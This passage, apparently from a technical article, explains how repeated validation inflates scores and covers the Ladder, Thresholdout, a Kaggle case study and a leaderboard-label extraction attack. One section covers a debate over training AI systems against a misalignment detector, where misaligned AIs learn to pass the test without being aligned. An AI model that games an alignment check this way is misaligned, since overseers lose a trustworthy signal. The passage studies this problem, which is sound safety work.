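The guarantee is weak for ordinary amounts of data. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the theorem only guarantees an error below about 25 percentage points, even with the best choice of η. The Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. Their version of the Ladder set its own step size from the standard error of the difference between two submissions, and they adapted the attack to combine only guesses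 that had raised the released score. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, while the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of k random guesses.

The Ladder could not easily replace a fitness function, because evolution needs to rank the candidates in each generation and most of them would get the same score. It is better suited to checking occasionally whether the current champion has really improved.

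Running searches in parallel can also increase the number of validation conditions needed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one competitor holds several accounts, the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By the same reasoning, fifty copies of a search that shared their results but used separate Ladders would need about fifty times as many validation conditions. Sending all submissions through a single Ladder would avoid this.

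### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take advantage of the fact that the search already knows its training scores. Their method, Thresholdout, reveals something new only when a training score is misleading. For each policy, it follows these steps:

1. It computes the policy's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
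2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus a small random amount, it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score plus a small random amount, and takes one off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 3 points, a policy that scores 82 in training and 81 on the holdout set would normally get the answer 82. One that scores 95 in training and 78 on the holdout set would get an answer close to 78, and the budget would shrink by one. The use of random amounts comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's data. The random amounts keep each answer from depending much on any single holdout condition, which makes it hard for the search to fit its policies to those conditions.

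Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until the search has submitted B policies whose training scores are badly off. For small B and m policies in total, this requires on the order of B × ln(m/β)/τ² holdout conditions. That number grows only with the logarithm of m, so the search can check a huge number of policies as long as few have overfitted.

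The constants in the theorem are very large. For 1,000 policies, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, it requires about 17 million holdout conditions, compared with roughly 500 for a list of policies fixed in advance. Thresholdout may work with far fewer conditions than the theorem requires, but then the researcher can't rely on the proof. The budget could also run out quickly in a search with a small training set, where most later candidates are likely to be overfitted.

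### Do real searches wear out their validation sets?

In one real competition, teams did not overfit to the public leaderboard, although theory shows that repeated submissions can cause this. Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used 8,400 others. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the others, but the difference was within the normal variation between random splits of the data. Replacing the leaderboard with the Ladder barely changed the rankings.

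Blum and Hardt suggest that such reuse is sometimes harmless because competitors who only check whether their latest submission is well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. The competitors also averaged only nine submissions each. On 3,600 examples, the attack would raise the score of random guesses to about 51% with nine submissions, and to about 83% with 10,000, the number of scorings in the racing-car experiment.

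An automated search can easily make that many queries, and it usually responds to small differences in score that a person might ignore. This makes it more like the attack than like these competitors, although ordinary mutation extracts hidden labels far less efficiently. The size of the validation set also matters. Lumer and colleagues found with their research agent that GEPA's gains on 24 validation tasks were already overstated after only a few candidates.

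Automated research adds another layer of search. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that look for ways to correct faults in a language model's behaviour. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, tries it for about 30 minutes on one processor and repeats this many times to raise scores on safety benchmarks. The best method is then tested on a held-out benchmark. Because the agents use the safety benchmark scores to guide their search, those benchmarks are training conditions, even if each training run keeps its own data separate from them. The held-out benchmark remains a fair test only if its results don't decide which agents or methods the researchers develop further.

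### Rejecting candidates at random

In a 2025 forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argues that not every use of a validation score weakens it. He imagines developers who have many ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals they intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but small changes to a misaligned AI would let it pass.

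If the developers train the AI to pass the test, it will probably learn to pass whether or not it is aligned, so the chance that it is aligned stays near 10%. Suppose instead that they pick an idea at random, train an AI without using the test, discard the AI if it fails and start again with another idea. The first AI to pass then has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many they discarded before it.

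In general, let b be the share of good candidates, p the share of good candidates that pass, and q the share of bad candidates that pass. The chance that a passing candidate is good is

bp / (bp + (1 − b)q).

With b = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the chance that a passing candidate is good is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. Getting a pass takes 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 attempts on average. MacDermott acknowledges that if only 1% of candidates are good and they are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the chance only to about 2%.

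MacDermott concludes that Goodhart's law doesn't apply to this procedure, which is true in the sense that searching longer doesn't make a pass less informative. But the procedure keeps candidates that score above a threshold, which is the basic model Manheim and Garrabrant use to describe Goodhart effects, and the passing candidates' scores will still be too high on average.

A stricter threshold can also backfire. Suppose that 1% of candidates succeed in 80% of conditions and nearly all the rest in 50%. The validation set has 20 conditions. Now add one candidate in 1,000 that succeeds in all 20 because of some peculiarity of the set but is useless elsewhere:

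| Successes required | Chance that a passing candidate is good | The same, with one misleading candidate in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 52% | 48% |
| 18 of 20 | 91% | 63% |
| 20 of 20 | 99% | 10% |

Requiring a perfect score excludes nearly all the good candidates but none of the misleading ones. A search that returns the best of N candidates in effect raises the threshold as N grows, so it can have the same problem even if nobody chose a strict threshold. Rejecting candidates that score below a fixed threshold avoids this if the threshold is moderate and set in advance.

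The calculation also assumes that every attempt is a fresh random draw. MacDermott notes that researchers usually let earlier validation scores guide what they try next, which makes overfitting possible, though in practice much less of a problem than with direct training. Evolutionary search is even further from random sampling, because its new candidates are modified copies of those that did well.

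*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott's post, objects that even randomly drawn ideas may share flaws because they come from one community. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but developers who keep trying ideas until one passes will get a good AI only about 35% of the time, because in the second case they eventually accept a bad one. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is only about 19%, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

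The reply's main argument is that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of good after a pass = (p/q) × odds of good before the test.

Training on the test usually lowers p/q, but it may also raise the share of good candidates. Without training on the test, the AIs in the original example have 1 to 9 odds of being aligned, and p/q = 9 gives those that pass even odds. If training on the test made 60% of the AIs aligned but let every AI pass, the test would be useless, yet the developers would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned AI instead of 50%. It also matters whether developers can retry, because a developer who can afford only one training run can't reject its result and start again.

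Ordinary validation sets involve the same choice, since adding validation conditions to the training set may improve the policies that the search finds but makes those conditions useless for checking the result. Backwarding may have lost on two of the data sets in Žegklitz and Pošík's study because it held back too much. In MacDermott's example, training on the test gains nothing because passing it is so easy to fake. Performing well in twenty varied mazes is much harder to fake than answering a single question correctly, so training on the mazes is more likely to produce real skill.

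### Validation conditions from the same source

None of these methods protects against a change in the source of the conditions, because a random split draws all three sets from the same source. If a generator puts a lamp above the exit of every maze, a policy that walks towards the light scores perfectly on all three sets but fails in mazes without a lamp. The guarantees for the Ladder and Thresholdout also apply only to the distribution their holdout conditions came from.

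To measure performance under shifted conditions, researchers have to hold out whole kinds of conditions instead of a random sample. They could train on mazes from some generators and validate on mazes from others, or hold out unfamiliar problem sizes, as Gallego recommends for GPU programs. How much they learn then depends on the number of kinds they hold out. Even 1,000 mazes from two new generators give little information about how a policy would do with a third.
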